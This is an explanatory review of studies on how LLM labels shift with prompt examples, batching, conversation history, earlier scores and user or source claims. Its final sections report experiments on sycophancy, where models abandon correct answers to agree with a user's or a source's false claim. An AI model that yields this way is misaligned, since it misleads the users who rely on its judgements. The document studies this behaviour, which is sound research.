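Swapping the labels of two categories in the examples, while keeping the correct definitions in the prompt, lowered Mistral's F1 from 0.774 to 0.455. This is close to the largest possible fall. Only about half the reports belong to those two categories, so a model that always followed the swapped examples would still score roughly 0.4. The share of reports that switched categories is a more direct measure. Of the reports Mistral had originally placed in either category, 65% moved to the other. For Llama, the figure was 79%.

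When the definitions and the examples were both swapped, Mistral's F1 recovered to 0.739 under the new mapping. So the model could use "terrorism" to mean assassinations, as long as the examples did too. The contrast was starker when Mishra and colleagues moved every definition to another label, instead of only two. Mistral's F1 under the new mapping was between 0.02 and 0.03 on all three datasets when the examples kept their old labels, and between 0.49 and 0.70 when the examples matched the new definitions.

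The examples influenced labels less on the other two datasets, at least for the larger model. When only the examples were wrong, Llama switched labels on 20% of the protest reports and 9% of the manifesto sentences in the swapped categories. Most of this resistance seems to have come from the label names rather than the definitions. With swapped examples and no other information about the labels, Llama's F1 on the manifesto sentences was about 0.46. Adding a bare list of label names raised it to 0.54, and adding the full codebook left it unchanged. The pattern on the protest reports was similar.

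Another test suggests that label names matter more on some datasets than on others. In the prompts that swapped only the definitions, the researchers replaced the label names with neutral identifiers. Mistral's F1 under the new mapping more than doubled on the protest reports, from 0.22 to 0.48, but rose only from 0.37 to 0.40 on the violence reports. The violence prompts had 20 examples, compared with 10 for protests and 8 for manifestos, and their examples agreed with one another more often. Either difference could explain why the examples outweighed the definitions so clearly on the violence reports, but the study did not test them separately.

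### What similar examples add

When the examples did not conflict with the definitions, adding retrieved examples to the normal codebook raised Mistral's F1 from 0.548 to 0.774 on the violence reports and from 0.404 to 0.551 on the manifesto sentences. One possible explanation is that the examples helped the model understand the definitions.

Mishra and colleagues checked this by leaving the language model out. They took the same retrieved examples and assigned whichever label was most common among them, a method called nearest-neighbour classification. On the violence reports this simple vote had an F1 of 0.760. Across the two tasks, and in both the development and the test data, it recovered 74% to 93% of the gain that Mistral got from the examples. The vote never uses the definitions, so most of the gain was available without them. (The gain on protest reports was too small for a meaningful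 percentage.)

This doesn't prove that the model was counting labels, because two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. The model also did better than the vote when the examples had conflicting labels. In the quarter of violence reports where the two leading labels had the most similar support, Mistral was right 58% of the time, compared with 49% for the vote. When all 20 examples had the same label, both were right about 97% of the time.

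Random examples gave more than a third of the gain that similar examples did on the violence reports, raising Mistral's F1 to 0.635, but they didn't help on the other two datasets. On the manifesto sentences, excluding examples from the same manifesto reduced F1 from 0.551 to 0.483, so a researcher labelling manifestos from a new party should expect a smaller improvement.

### Errors that survive the right definition

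The swap experiments suggest that models rarely follow a definition when it conflicts with other cues. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) report seemingly mixed results in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*. They tested nine models on five datasets of toxic, hateful or offensive comments. Each model first labelled 1,000 comments per dataset from a prompt that gave only the name of the category. It then labelled them again using the dataset's own definition, four random examples, both, or a definition from elsewhere.

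Overall, better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models had made with the bare prompt. At least half of those prompts contained a borrowed definition, which might be expected to help less, but the averages for the datasets' own definitions point to a similar rate. Those definitions changed 11.3% of the labels and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. With two labels, every change either fixes an error or creates one, so about 6.5% of the labels went from wrong to right, which is a third of the original errors, and 4.8% went from right to wrong.

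The models also had to state their confidence from 0 to 100. They corrected about half of the errors they had made with a confidence of 60 to 70, but only a fifth of those above 90. Some of the uncorrected errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, in which case the models were right not to change their answers. The researchers repeated the test on a dataset designed to reduce a known labelling bias against comments that mention or come from certain groups, and the correction rates were no higher. This makes that bias an unlikely explanation, but ordinary labelling mistakes could still be one.

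Yet the same models responded readily to definitions that did not fit the data. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), the researchers' summary for general readers, gives the example of a player who writes "you are awful at this". The comment may be toxic by the standards of an online game, but it does not attack a protected group. Given a narrow definition of hate speech written for Twitter, the models changed 23.1% of their labels and flagged a share of comments 12 percentage points below the true share. With a broad definition of toxicity in games, the flagged share was 13 points above the true share. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition was in the prompt, so it could not be used to detect an unsuitable definition.

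One borrowed definition, from a dataset of comments on Fox News articles, gave an accuracy of 82.6% on the other datasets, against 82.0% when each dataset was labelled with its own definition. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 82.6% leaves out the Fox News comments, which were among the hardest to label.

### Why the results differ

Mishra and colleagues placed a hate speech definition under the label "toxic", which is a narrow but possible reading of the word. This moves the boundary between the labels and leaves their meanings roughly intact. Casanova and colleagues put the definition of assassination under the name "terrorism", which requires the model to use the word for a different concept. The evidence is consistent with models that adjust a label's boundary to match a definition but seldom rename a category because of a definition alone.

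A model can change many of its labels when the definition changes and still keep its confident mistakes, because borderline comments, like the genius comment, flip more easily than clear ones. If a broader definition raised every comment's score for "toxic" by the same moderate amount, many comments would flip but the confident mistakes would remain. This explanation is simplified, since real definitions affect some comments more than others and the models reported their own confidence.

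The studies also measured adherence differently. In the swap experiments, each text has one answer that follows the altered codebook. Casanova and colleagues had no labels showing how each comment should be classified under a borrowed definition. They could see that a narrow definition reduced the number of flagged comments, but not whether the model had dropped the right ones. Their data therefore don't fully support their conclusion that models faithfully follow unsuitable definitions. The models moved in the expected direction, but they could also have done so by becoming more cautious overall.

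The choice of examples explains another apparent disagreement, over how much examples help. In the toxicity study, four random examples raised accuracy only from 80.3% to 81.5%. The large gains for political texts came from 8 to 20 examples that closely resembled the text being labelled.

### Showing the model the answer

Resistance to the prompt is sometimes useful. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) put the text to be labelled among the examples, with its label, and then asked the model to label it, so the model could copy the answer. Their main tests used posts that human annotators had labelled for emotions or moral themes, which people often disagree about.

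The more capable models usually copied the human label when it was in the prompt, but they copied a random label put in its place much less often. On a set of tweets labelled for emotion, their answers were closer to the original human label than to the random one, even though the prompt contained only the random one. Smaller models tended to copy whatever label the prompt contained.

Six of the researchers' colleagues judged the human labels on some of the tweets without knowing what the model had done. They found the label reasonable in 42 of 60 cases where GPT-4o mini had copied it, but in only 12 of 39 where it had not. In 31 of those 39 cases, they preferred the model's label. The judges were all male student researchers in their twenties, a narrow group for questions about emotion, so this is only modest evidence that some of the model's apparent errors that persist under every prompt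 are mistakes in the human labels.

This result differs from the one for the violence reports, where wrong labels on examples changed most of the model's answers. In that experiment, every example from the two categories had its label swapped, so the wrong labels formed a consistent rule. Here, a single odd label appeared among examples with their normal labels, so it conflicted with both the model's prior knowledge and the rest of the prompt. As in the comparison of random and flipped labels, models are more likely to follow wrong labels that agree with one another.

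### Would it happen in practice?

Nearly all the models in these experiments were open-weight, many had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none was newer than early 2025. Llama 3.3 70B was often less likely than Mistral-7B to follow misleading examples, but it was more likely to follow them on the violence reports, so the results show no simple trend to extrapolate to today's much stronger models.

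The conflicts were also artificial, since few researchers would swap the names of two categories. A team is more likely to create a conflict by revising its codebook and keeping its old examples. If the moderator decides that sarcasm no longer counts as toxic but leaves two sarcastic insults labelled "toxic" in the prompt, the swap experiments suggest that the old examples could largely cancel the new rule. But this revision only moves a boundary, and models followed changed boundaries more readily than new meanings for category names. None of these studies tested a revised boundary against examples labelled under the old one, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown. Relabelling the examples whenever the definition changes would avoid the conflict.

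## Experiments with earlier answers and neighbouring items in the prompt

A prompt can contain labelled texts even when nobody has added a demonstration. To save money, a moderator might paste 25 comments into one prompt and ask for 25 labels, or send comments one after another in the same conversation. Either way, when the model labels a comment, its input includes the labels it gave to earlier ones.

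A language model writes its labels from left to right, and each one depends on everything before it. *Auto-Demo Prompting* (2024) uses this by having the model write out every question with its answer, so that each pair serves as a demonstration for the questions that follow. The last item in a batch of 25 then has 24 demonstrations, but the model wrote all of their labels itself and nobody has checked them.

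Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, express the probability of a whole batch of labels as

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_k \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ stands for all $k$ texts and $y_t$ for the label of text number $t$. Other items can therefore affect a label in two ways, through their texts and through the labels already written. The first comment in a batch has no labels before it, but its label can still depend on the other 24 texts. In a conversation that sends one comment at a time, only earlier comments can have an effect.

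### Judgements at the end of a long conversation

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested 12 models from five providers on yes-or-no questions about code ("Is this code production-ready?"), forum comments and meals. Each model judged 21 test items of each kind, either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were about 90% "no", about 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit prepared these questions and answers in advance, using correct verdicts on clear cases, such as rejecting code with an obvious security hole. Each combination was repeated ten times, for a total of 84,088 calls.

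The probability of an answer shifted by about five percentage points on average. In 15.3% of combinations, the most common of the ten answers differed from the most common answer in a fresh conversation. For code, the figure was 29%.

The model's answers shifted more on items it had answered inconsistently in fresh conversations. The effect size $d$ (the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts) was −0.36 for items with the most evenly split answers and −0.15 for items it had always answered the same way. The average shifts were 13.5 and 4.1 percentage points, respectively. Five earlier turns had about as much effect as fifty. Temkit did not test fewer than five, so a single earlier answer might be enough to produce the effect.

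The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit concludes that the models followed the majority answer in the history, with an additional lean towards "no". But the paper defines its bias score as the change in the probability of that majority answer, and the score averaged −0.113 after mostly negative histories, which means "no" became about 11 percentage points less likely. The paper's examples fit this reading. In fresh conversations, GPT-4.1 Nano judged a comment beginning "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard" inappropriate ten times out of ten. After ten mostly negative turns, it judged the comment appropriate every time. Token probabilities from two small models also shifted towards "yes" after both mostly positive and mostly negative histories.

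If the definition is right, all three kinds of history made "yes" more likely, by 11 points when the earlier answers were mostly "no", 10 when they were balanced and 5 when they were mostly "yes". The overall average of 5 points then understates the typical shift, because positive and negative scores partly cancel out. The models would not have been copying their earlier answers. The pattern looks more like a contrast effect, where a borderline comment seems acceptable after a series of terrible ones, combined with a general lean towards "yes" in longer conversations.

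Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, found a contrast effect in batches. They asked four models, all now old, to score passages for relevance to a search query, with either highly relevant or irrelevant passages at the start of the batch. Three of the models consistently gave the remaining passages lower scores after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones. The fourth, Llama 2 70B, did the same in the shortest batches but gave slightly higher scores in the longest.

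The size of Temkit's effect also depends on how answers that were neither "yes" nor "no" are counted. About 7% of responses were of this kind, many of them replies such as "This depends on…" from Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 30B. They were more common in fresh conversations (9.7%) than after a history (6.3% to 7.4%). Temkit calculated that the overall $d$ of −0.17 could range from −0.03 to −0.32 if all these responses were counted in the least or most favourable way. Neither extreme is likely, and leaving out Opus made no difference.

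There is only weak evidence on whether the position of earlier answers in a conversation matters. Temkit placed five mostly negative turns at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced 50-turn conversation, and found nearly the same shift each time. But fully balanced 50-turn histories shifted the same two models by about as much, so those five turns may have had no effect in any position. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), which measured how far a behaviour in one turn carries over into later ones, found that the most recent turn had the strongest influence and the two before it had less.

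In a follow-up, three small models judged all 21 items of a kind in one conversation, so the history consisted of their own answers. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100% by the 14th item. Temkit describes this as possible self-reinforcing drift, but notes that bad items should get more "no" answers anyway. Comparing each item with its own result in a fresh conversation removes that problem. By this measure, the sorted order had an average bias score of only −0.015, while alternating good and bad items gave a score of −0.116. Alternating prevented a trend over the conversation but did not bring the answers closer to those from fresh conversations.

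### The same item in different batches

Xie and Alanwar tested batches on three tasks: rating the harm in social-media comments, grading short answers to science questions and predicting the star rating of a review. For each task, models judged 2,000 items one at a time. The researchers then split the same items into random batches of 25, three times. They turned each rating into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an answer was fully correct.

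One student answered a question about organisms with "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which the human grader marked correct. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, also marked it correct when grading the answer alone, with a probability of 0.97. In two random batches, the model marked the answer only partially correct, with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85, and in a third it marked the answer correct again, so its confidence did not indicate that the grade was unstable.

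In five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harm and short answers. Any small change to the prompt would have changed some of these decisions. Renaming the items or rewording the instruction changed at most 4% to 8% of decisions, depending on the model and task, and server noise changed about 0.5% to 2%. New batches exceeded the largest of these baselines by 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points. In four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions, 4 to 9 points above those models' baselines.

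AUROC, a common measure of quality, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen harmful comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Batching changed it only slightly for the five smaller models, by between −0.033 and +0.010. Yet Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches, a drop of more than a third, while its AUROC rose slightly. A team that checked only AUROC would have missed this drop.

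Smaller batches helped only modestly. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those made on single items, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty items per prompt.

Star ratings were much more stable. A new batch changed the predicted number of stars for 16% to 21% of reviews, but changed whether a review was predicted to have at least four stars for only 3% to 4%. The models did this task very well, with an AUROC of 0.96, and most changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the four-star threshold. Before the experiment, Xie and Alanwar set a minimum effect size for claiming that the problem was general. The effect on star ratings fell below that minimum, so they limit their claim to judgements with real ambiguity.

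None of these nine models is a leading commercial one. In an earlier test, Xie and Alanwar used a closed model from a system that moderates Chinese video comments. Judging comments in batches of 16 instead of one at a time changed 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions on two datasets, while repeating an identical run changed 1.7% and 1.5%.

### Order, slot and membership

Moving a comment to a new random batch changes which other comments appear with it (the batch's membership), its own position (its slot) and the order of its neighbours. Xie and Alanwar created batches that changed some of these and kept the others fixed. The table shows the share of decisions that changed, averaged over the five smaller models.

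| Change to the prompt | Harm | Short answers | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same batch, reworded instruction | 5.4% | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Same slot and neighbours, neighbours reordered | 9.7% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| Same neighbours, whole batch shuffled | 13.6% | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Same slot, new neighbours | 12.9% | 13.3% | 3.2% |
| New random batch | 14.8% | 14.9% | 3.6% |

Reordering the neighbours alone changed nearly one decision in ten on the two harder tasks. This drift is arbitrary, since the prompt still contained the same comments. Replacing all 24 neighbours had an effect only about one point larger than shuffling the batch.

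That small difference understates the neighbours' effect, because it overlaps with the effect of shuffling. A borderline comment that would flip with new neighbours may already have flipped after the shuffle. Xie and Alanwar therefore used a model in which a decision depends on whether a hidden score passes a threshold. They estimated that batch membership alone accounts for 11% to 22% of the difference in scores between batches.

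The model's decisions were most stable for items in first place. When only the order of the neighbouring items changed, 4% of these decisions changed, compared with 10% to 12% in the other slots tested. One likely reason is that the model has not yet written any other labels when it judges the first item.

The researchers tested the influence of earlier labels directly by stopping the model just before it labelled a chosen item and editing what came before. When they kept the neighbours' texts but replaced their labels with those from a batch in which the item had different neighbours, 7% to 23% of decisions changed. When they replaced the texts but kept the labels, 9% to 26% changed. Replacing both changed 9% to 22%, much less than the sum of the separate effects.

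Both the texts and the labels therefore matter, but these percentages probably exaggerate their separate effects. After either edit, the labels in the prompt no longer belong to the texts beside them, and that mismatch may itself affect the model's decisions. A gentler edit replaced the earlier labels with the ones the model had given the same neighbours when it judged each one alone. These labels mostly fitted the texts, and only 2% to 12% of decisions changed.

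### Why voting removes so few flips

Xie and Alanwar tried to reduce label flips by shuffling each batch several times and taking the most common label for each item. When they compared the majority labels from two different batches, 60% to 69% of the original flips remained with five orders per batch. With nine orders, which require nine times as many model calls as a single order, 52% to 60% remained.

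Shuffling cannot remove the effect of batch membership, because each comment keeps the same neighbours. But the larger problem is that majority votes settle borderline cases slowly. Suppose a model calls the genius comment toxic in 55% of random batches. Two batches then disagree about it 49.5% of the time, and two majority votes, each over nine independent batches, still disagree 47% of the time. Voting helps much more when the model leans clearly one way. For a comment that it calls toxic in only 20% of batches, the same procedure lowers disagreement from 32% to about 4%. Under Xie and Alanwar's model, a majority vote over nine orders would leave 42% to 45% of flips even if batch membership had no effect.

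Taking a majority vote over many different batches does not recover the labels a model gives when it sees one item at a time. The majority label from 15 random batches still differed from the single-item label for 8% to 18% of items, compared with 11% to 20% for one batch. So batching also has a systematic effect on many items. Where the two labels differed, the batch majority agreed with the human label more often than the single-item label did in four of the ten combinations of model and task, so the single-item labels are not necessarily right.

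Training can reduce the effect of order without repeated calls to the model. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, studied models that score several search results in one prompt. They trained the models with a penalty for giving the same result different scores in two orders. With this training, a single order gave more stable selections than the average of ten orders did without it, although order still had some effect.

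### The case for batching

In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should put many more texts and questions in each prompt. Answering four questions about 100,000 texts takes 400,000 calls with one text and one question per prompt, but only 4,000 with 25 texts and all four questions per prompt. The larger batches cost over 80% less because researchers send the codebook fewer times.

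Eight commercial models labelled 3,962 tweets from Gilardi and colleagues' study, in batches of up to 1,000. For six of the models, accuracy in batches of 100 was within two points of accuracy on single tweets. In very large batches, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points of accuracy and often gave answers in an unusable format.

Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, also got good results when four models selected studies for a medical review in batches of 100. GPT-5 mini found 88% of the relevant studies in batches of 200 but 48% in batches of 400.

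Batching sometimes improved accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% of the relevant studies when it judged studies one at a time and 98% when it judged them in batches of 200. Several models in Pipal and colleagues' test became better at identifying a tweet's topic in larger batches, perhaps because the other tweets showed them the range of topics.

These results are compatible with Xie and Alanwar's. With two possible labels, let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the error rates under two ways of batching, and let $e_{AB}$ be the share of texts that are wrong under both. The flip rate is then

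$$F = e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}$$

In the example of the moderation team with 100 comments, each prompt produced 12 errors, 5 of which were the same for both prompts, so 14 labels differed. With accuracy still at 88% for each prompt, the number of differing labels could have ranged from 0, if all 12 errors were shared, to 24, if none were.

Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and kept that order throughout, and Fagerberg and colleagues also used one fixed order. Neither study could therefore observe whether a text's label changed when it moved to a different batch of the same size. Pipal and colleagues did not compare the labels from batches with those from single tweets, but someone still could, because they published the raw outputs. Their experiment may also have produced fewer label flips than Xie and Alanwar's, because each of its prompts included two labelled examples per category,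 which might have given the models a more stable standard.

Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had two models decide which studies belonged in five software engineering reviews, judging the studies either singly or in batches of 20. Batching changed 6% to 27% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions, depending on the review, and 1% to 14% of GPT-5 mini's. With batching, Llama's F2 score, a version of F1 that penalises missed studies more heavily, rose for two reviews and fell for the other three. In one review, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.46 even though batching corrected 29 decisions and made 85 worse.

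Pipal and colleagues also argue that the error from batching is smaller than the disagreement between human coders, which was 6% to 21% on these tweets. But they measure that error as a change in accuracy, which can hide flipped labels because those that become correct offset those that become wrong. The share of labels that flip would be fairer to compare with the disagreement rate, and the 11% to 22% that Xie and Alanwar found is not clearly smaller than the rate for human coders.

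Batching can also change the totals, because not all flips cancel out. It raised the share of studies that Llama included by 4 to 11 percentage points in the four reviews where fewer than 20% of studies were relevant, and lowered it by 25 points in the one review where about half were. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may move towards including a middling share of each batch, though they had only one balanced review. *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (2024) found that batch size also affected GPT-4's sensitivity when labelling violent posts on an online forum.

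### The cost of keeping texts apart

Prompt caching can provide much of the saving from batching while keeping each text in its own prompt. Many providers store the unchanging first part of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt begins the same way. If the codebook has $S$ tokens, each text has $L$, and cached tokens cost a fraction $c$ of the normal price, Xie and Alanwar put the input cost of a text in its own prompt at $cS + L$. The cost per text in a batch of $k$ without caching is $S/k + L$.

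Suppose a codebook has 2,000 tokens, a comment has 50 and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. A separate prompt for each comment costs as much as 2,050 full-price tokens without caching and 250 with it. In batches of 25, each comment costs 130 without caching and 58 with it. Caching cuts the cost of separate prompts by almost 90%, although batches remain cheaper. For caching to work, the codebook must come before the comment, and some providers do not cache prompts shorter than a few thousand tokens. These figures exclude the cost of the model's answers.

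Another way to save is to ask several questions about a text in one prompt. In Pipal and colleagues' test, every model except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 points of its single-question accuracy with up to ten questions per prompt. They tested this only in batches of 25 and 250, but a researcher can ask several questions about one comment without adding other people's comments to the prompt.

Pipal and colleagues estimate that answering four questions about 100,000 tweets with a mid-priced model costs about $337 with separate prompts and under $50 with batching. Many research projects could afford the difference, especially if they used separate prompts only for borderline texts, but it would be much harder to justify for a platform that labels billions of comments.

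### Earlier scores for the same text

A prompt may also contain an earlier verdict on the text the model is judging. This happens when a system asks for revisions until a judge approves the result, and each new request includes the previous score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of such scores with 20 fixed texts, including summaries, stories and code reviews. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random from 0 to just under the acceptance threshold of 4.

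Across 192,000 attempted evaluations, seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included this information. The average drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's fell by 14.

Kapetanovic and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number seen beforehand. In a closer test with GPT-4.1 and one story, the average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. It made almost no difference whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, which does not fit anchoring well. GPT-4.1 may have responded to the text having failed before, rather than to the number. The prompts with earlier scores also included an attempt number, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the score.

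The researchers also used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories of compliance. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw the message alone, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. For the other 219 messages, the researchers made up a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these messages correctly when the prompt contained no label, but it switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 (10.2%) when the prompt included it.

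Telling the model to disregard the earlier evaluation had mixed results. On the 219 messages, the instruction removed the average accuracy loss of 7.8 points. In a test with GPT-4.1 and one summary, the instruction did not reduce the drop in scores, and asking the model to reason step by step made the drop larger.

It is unclear how much of this is a mistake by the model. The prompts presented random scores and wrong labels as genuine earlier evaluations, which a sensible judge would give some weight. Giving them weight could only do harm in this experiment, because every earlier label was wrong. In a working system, many earlier labels would be right, and following them would sometimes correct the model's own errors. To test whether a model gives earlier labels too much weight, researchers would have to include correct labels as well and tell the model how reliable their source is.

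## Experiments with stated opinions: when a shifted label is sycophancy

A prompt can contain opinions about a text, such as an earlier label or a remark from the user. For example, the moderator might say, "This one looks toxic to me." If the model then changes its label for the genius comment, the change is sycophancy only if the model gave the remark more weight than the evidence warranted. It is hard to decide how much weight is warranted.

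### How much should a remark count?

Bayes' rule gives an ideal answer:

$$\frac{P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{remark})}{P(\text{not toxic}\mid\text{remark})}=\frac{P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{not toxic})}\times\frac{P(\text{remark}\mid\text{toxic})}{P(\text{remark}\mid\text{not toxic})}$$

Suppose the model on its own gives the genius comment a 0.45 probability of being toxic, and the moderator is right about 80% of the time on both toxic and non-toxic comments. The last fraction is then 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the probability should rise to 0.77, so the model should change its label. If the comment had started at 0.05, the same remark should raise the probability only to 0.17. A model that switched to "toxic" in that case would be giving the remark too much weight.

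In practice nobody knows these numbers, which makes sycophancy hard to measure. *BASIL* (2025) criticises the two usual methods. Counting changed answers does not account for the possibility that the user's remark was real evidence. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, which subjective tasks often lack, and it only detects changes for the worse. Most experiments avoid the problem by using factual questions and a user who is plainly wrong.

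### Approval or too much trust in the prompt?

The older explanation of sycophancy is that training rewarded models for agreeing with users. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) showed in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that chat models echoed the views of users who described themselves in the prompt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people, and the preference models developers train on people's choices, often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. Developers use such preferences to train chat models, so this step, called preference training, seemed likely to be the cause of sycophancy.

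To find out when sycophancy appears, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026) tested three open model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. Models first learn to predict raw text, then learn from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then go through preference training. On three sycophancy benchmarks, the models already had at least 92% of their later score before preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

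On the benchmark from Perez and colleagues, models trained only on raw text already sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time when choosing between two options. This is strong evidence that preference training is not the only cause of sycophancy. Preference training could still contribute indirectly through fine-tuning, because developers often take the example answers from other chat models, which may have become sycophantic through their own preference training.

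Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose a different explanation in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They argue that models give too much weight to claims in the prompt generally, not only to the user's. Both explanations could be partly right, since training for approval might be one reason models trust the prompt too much. But the explanations make different predictions. If models mainly seek approval, a claim should have the most influence when it comes from the user, and it should matter whether the user will see the answer.

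### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna on multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly on its own. They then added a sentence supporting the wrong answer that another model found most plausible. In some prompts, the user said "I believe the answer is" followed by that answer. In others, the claim came from a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool.

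The models followed false claims from every type of source, but they followed apparently credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%). An answer from the lookup tool was especially influential, but a user's report of that answer influenced most models nearly as much.

In another test, the user supported one wrong answer and a more credible source supported another. The researchers swapped the two answers between the user and the source, so that a difference in plausibility could not explain the result. When the models changed their answer, they sided with the source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin.

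The user had more influence than an unnamed third party. This could be a sign of approval-seeking, but a model might also reasonably assume that the person asking knows more about the question than a random friend does.

Two other studies also found that users have less influence than credible sources. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions that read "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. In most of the models, it had a larger effect than a user who claimed to be an expert.

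Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small models evidence that could correct their mistakes. The models corrected 54% to 64% of their errors when the evidence appeared as a reference note, and 40% to 56% when the user presented the same text as their own belief, starting with "I think". A mainly sycophantic model should not have corrected fewer errors when the evidence came from the user, although "I think" also makes a claim sound less certain.

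### Does it matter who sees the answer?

A model might detect that the user is wrong and agree anyway because the user will read the answer. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases they also told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness.

The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The models had processed the instruction, since they could identify who would receive the answer and used this information in a separate choice where one option earned points only if the user received the response.

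This result makes it unlikely that the models were deliberately giving the user a more agreeable answer than they would give a grader, at least on questions like these. They could still have learned in training to agree regardless of who is watching. The result also doesn't show what happens when approval is at stake, because both prompts said that only correctness counted. The models may also have understood the statement about the grader without believing it. Because they answered with a single letter, the test could not detect flattery, softened criticism or other ways of pleasing a user.

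### The cost of suppressing updating

If sycophancy is a form of excessive updating, models that resist the user may also resist good evidence. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer when the user suggested it and when a credible source did. The model had initially answered half the questions wrong, and for these the suggested answer was correct.

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% of the time, compared with 78%), but it also adopted the credible source's suggestion much less often (27%, compared with 98%).

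These figures are averages over correct and wrong suggestions, with half of each. Opus's average of 27% means that it accepted at most 54% of the credible source's correct suggestions, and fewer if it accepted any wrong ones. Sonnet's average of 98% means that it accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Opus rejected too many correct suggestions and Sonnet accepted too many wrong ones, so a sycophancy score alone would be misleading for either model.

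Telling a model to resist the user had a similar drawback. System prompts that warned only about the user's opinion also made the models less likely to follow credible sources. Across the four frontier models, the declines in following the user and in following credible sources had a correlation of 0.87.

The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each weight $w$ (one of the model's internal numbers), they estimated how much setting it to zero would suppress sycophantic answers, using

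$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a sycophantic answer, which rises as the answer becomes less likely. They averaged this over 512 examples, excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero. That is about one weight in ten million.

On new questions with the same kinds of user remarks, removing the chosen weights reduced the share of answers that Llama changed from 57.4% to 37.5%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. Llama's scores on general tests stayed close to their original level. But both models became less responsive to reliable sources, although the researchers had used no examples with such sources to choose the weights.

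The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported, before and after pruning. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so an increase of 6 multiplies the odds by about 400.

| Claim in the prompt | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Wrong answer from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
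| Right answer from the user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

This reduced the influence of a user's wrong claim on Llama by 35%, but it reduced the influence of a reliable source's correct claim even more, by 53%. Qwen did better, with reductions of 42% and 25% respectively.

When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share only some of their weights.

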